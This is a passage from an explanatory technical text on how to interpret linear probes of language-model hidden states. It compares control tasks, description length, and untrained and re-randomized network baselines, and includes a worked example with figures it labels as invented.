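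Selectivity was 20.6 even with random recurrent layers, so high selectivity also does not prove that training those layers helped encode a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if that is right, the property may come entirely from the word vectors and the architecture.

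Control accuracy also depends on the representation, since the same linear probe scored differently on ELMo and on the untrained LSTM. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection, based on a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the random tags from any representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one tag everywhere, so the best model for the task only memorizes each word's tag.

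*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids artificial labels by comparing a probe's accuracy on words that appeared in its training data with its accuracy on words that did not. For part-of-speech probes on a translation model, the gap was up to 24 points for static word vectors but less than 5 for the encoder's output states. This method does not work when the target is the word itself, because a classifier cannot predict a word that was never among its classes.

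Control tasks also measure something different when the target is an earlier word. To predict a random label for the word three steps back, a probe must identify that word from the state. Control accuracy at lag 3 is therefore another measure of recall, and subtracting it would remove what the researcher wants to measure.

Controls based on position are more useful for questions about history. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning succeeds when patched into the model. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.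 All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they used more than position.

Online coding is one way to measure description length. A sender encodes the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, for a receiver who already has the states. Both then fit the same probe to these labels, and the sender uses it to encode the labels up to 0.2%. They refit the probe and continue in growing blocks until all the labels are encoded. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gives it, so a probe that learns quickly produces a short code.

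For part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and the copy with random layers scored 95.7%. The difference was much clearer in the length of the codes for the same labels, which were 192 and 294 kilobits. With the word vectors alone, the code took 462 kilobits, so the trained layer saved 270 kilobits and the random layer saved 168, or 62% as much. Without the untrained copy, one would have credited all 270 kilobits to training.

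Each method addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with the same probe | Random weights are enough | The trained state only helps the probe guess |
| Best guess from later words | Context gives the word away | Random weights are enough |
| Control task | The probe memorizes a label for each word | Random weights are enough |
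| Description length | Similar accuracies hide a difference in how easily the probe learns | Where the difference comes from, unless the untrained network gets the same test |

### Reading the two curves

Suppose a researcher trains a left-to-right language model with one LSTM layer of 500 units, using Zhang and Bowman's initialization. She then fits a linear probe to identify earlier words from a list of 1,000. The probe accuracies and guessing rates in the table, all in percent, are invented. The theoretical ranges come from the accuracy formula. The upper end assumes evenly spread crosstalk, and the lower end assumes twice as much crosstalk.

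| Lag | Theory | Untrained, five seeds (range) | Best guess from later words | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 (96–98) | 12 | 78 |
| 3 | 68–97 | 74 (71–77) | 15 | 75 |
| 5 | 17–47 | 24 (21–27) | 16 | 33 |
| 10 | 1–2 | 4 (3–5) | 17 | 13 |

The accuracies at the four lags add up to 199 for both networks, so a comparison of totals would find no effect of training.

At lag 5 the trained network scores 9 points above the untrained one, well outside the range across untrained seeds, and it also beats the best guess from later words. Training therefore made this word easier to decode. The network may retain more of the word, or it may have moved the trace into a stronger direction that is easier for the probe to find. The state may also contain better information about context, which narrows the choice between candidates. A conditional probe that also receives the later words would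 test the last explanation. The range across untrained seeds doesn't measure variation between training runs, so confirming the difference would also require more than one trained model.

At lag 3, the trained and untrained networks both score 75%. The architecture and initial weights explain this accuracy, so it is not evidence that training taught the model to remember. But training may still have changed how the network stores the word. ELMo's second layer matched the untrained LSTM in accuracy while differing from it by more than ten points in selectivity, and comparing description lengths might also show a difference here.

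At lag 1 the trained network is 19 points worse, a change in the same direction as Zhang and Bowman found. A probe with a hidden layer, or one that also receives the LSTM's cell state, could help show whether the previous word is gone or only harder to decode.

Feucht and colleagues found a loss of this kind inside trained transformers. Their probes for the current and preceding tokens became much less accurate in early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They interpret this drop as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression. They did not test an untrained model, but random weights contain no information about which tokens form a name, so training is by far the most likely cause of such a selective loss.

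At lag 10 the trained network scores 13% and the untrained one 4%, but guessing from the later words alone could score 17%. The trained network may score higher because its state holds enough of the recent context to guess the word ten steps back, even if it retains no trace of the word itself.

None of these outcomes shows that the model uses the information. The untrained network is the clearest example, since a probe can identify the previous word 97% of the time even though the network hasn't learned to do anything with that word. A trace that survives training could also go unused. Garg notes that his floor and ceiling do not test causal use either, and points to interventions that do. Nullspace projection removes the directions that a linear probe uses to decode a property, and interchange interventions replace part of the state with the corresponding part from another input. If removing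 or replacing the decoded word changes the model's predictions in the expected way, that is evidence that the model uses it.

### When training changes the scale of the states

One objection to this procedure is that a freshly initialized network is the wrong comparison, because training changes the size of weights and activations. The probe might do better on a trained network merely because the activations are larger, or worse because the units saturate.

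Part of the objection concerns only the probe. Larger activations do not change m(k), because the best linear readout can undo any rescaling. But they can change the score of a probe with a weight penalty, a fixed learning rate or a hidden layer, especially when the untrained activations are as small as those in Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs. Rescaling every unit to variance 1 in both networks before fitting the probe removes most of this difference. This does not strengthen weak directions that combine many units, but those directions are part of the network's memory and should count in the comparison.

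Scale inside the network, by contrast, changes how long traces of past inputs last. A second baseline can account for this by using random networks whose weights match the trained network's in scale. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses such networks for another purpose, to test whether automated scores of how interpretable a model's features are differ between trained and random transformers. For each weight matrix in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, it draws new Gaussian entries with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. One version also replaces the word vectors, and another keeps the trained ones. The scores were broadly similar for trained and randomized models.

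The first baseline for a memory probe, the network at its initial weights, shows what the model could recall before training. The second, the re-randomized network, shows what weights of the same scale as the trained ones could recall without their learned arrangement. If a trained model beats both, neither initialization nor scale explains its memory. If it beats only the first, the change in scale may be enough to explain the improvement.

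The re-randomized network can also have poor memory because matching the variance of a matrix does not preserve its eigenvalues, on which memory depends. If training doubled the standard deviation of the recurrent weights in Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, random weights of the same size would have a gain of 2.6, which is above the critical value of 2 and could make the network unstable. The trained weights might be arranged in a way that avoids this. In a transformer of width 768, doubling the standard deviation of the query and key weights raises that of the attention scores from 0.31 to 1.2, which makes attention far less even. A low score for the re-randomized network may therefore mean only that random weights of that size give poor memory, so the network at its initial weights should remain the main baseline.
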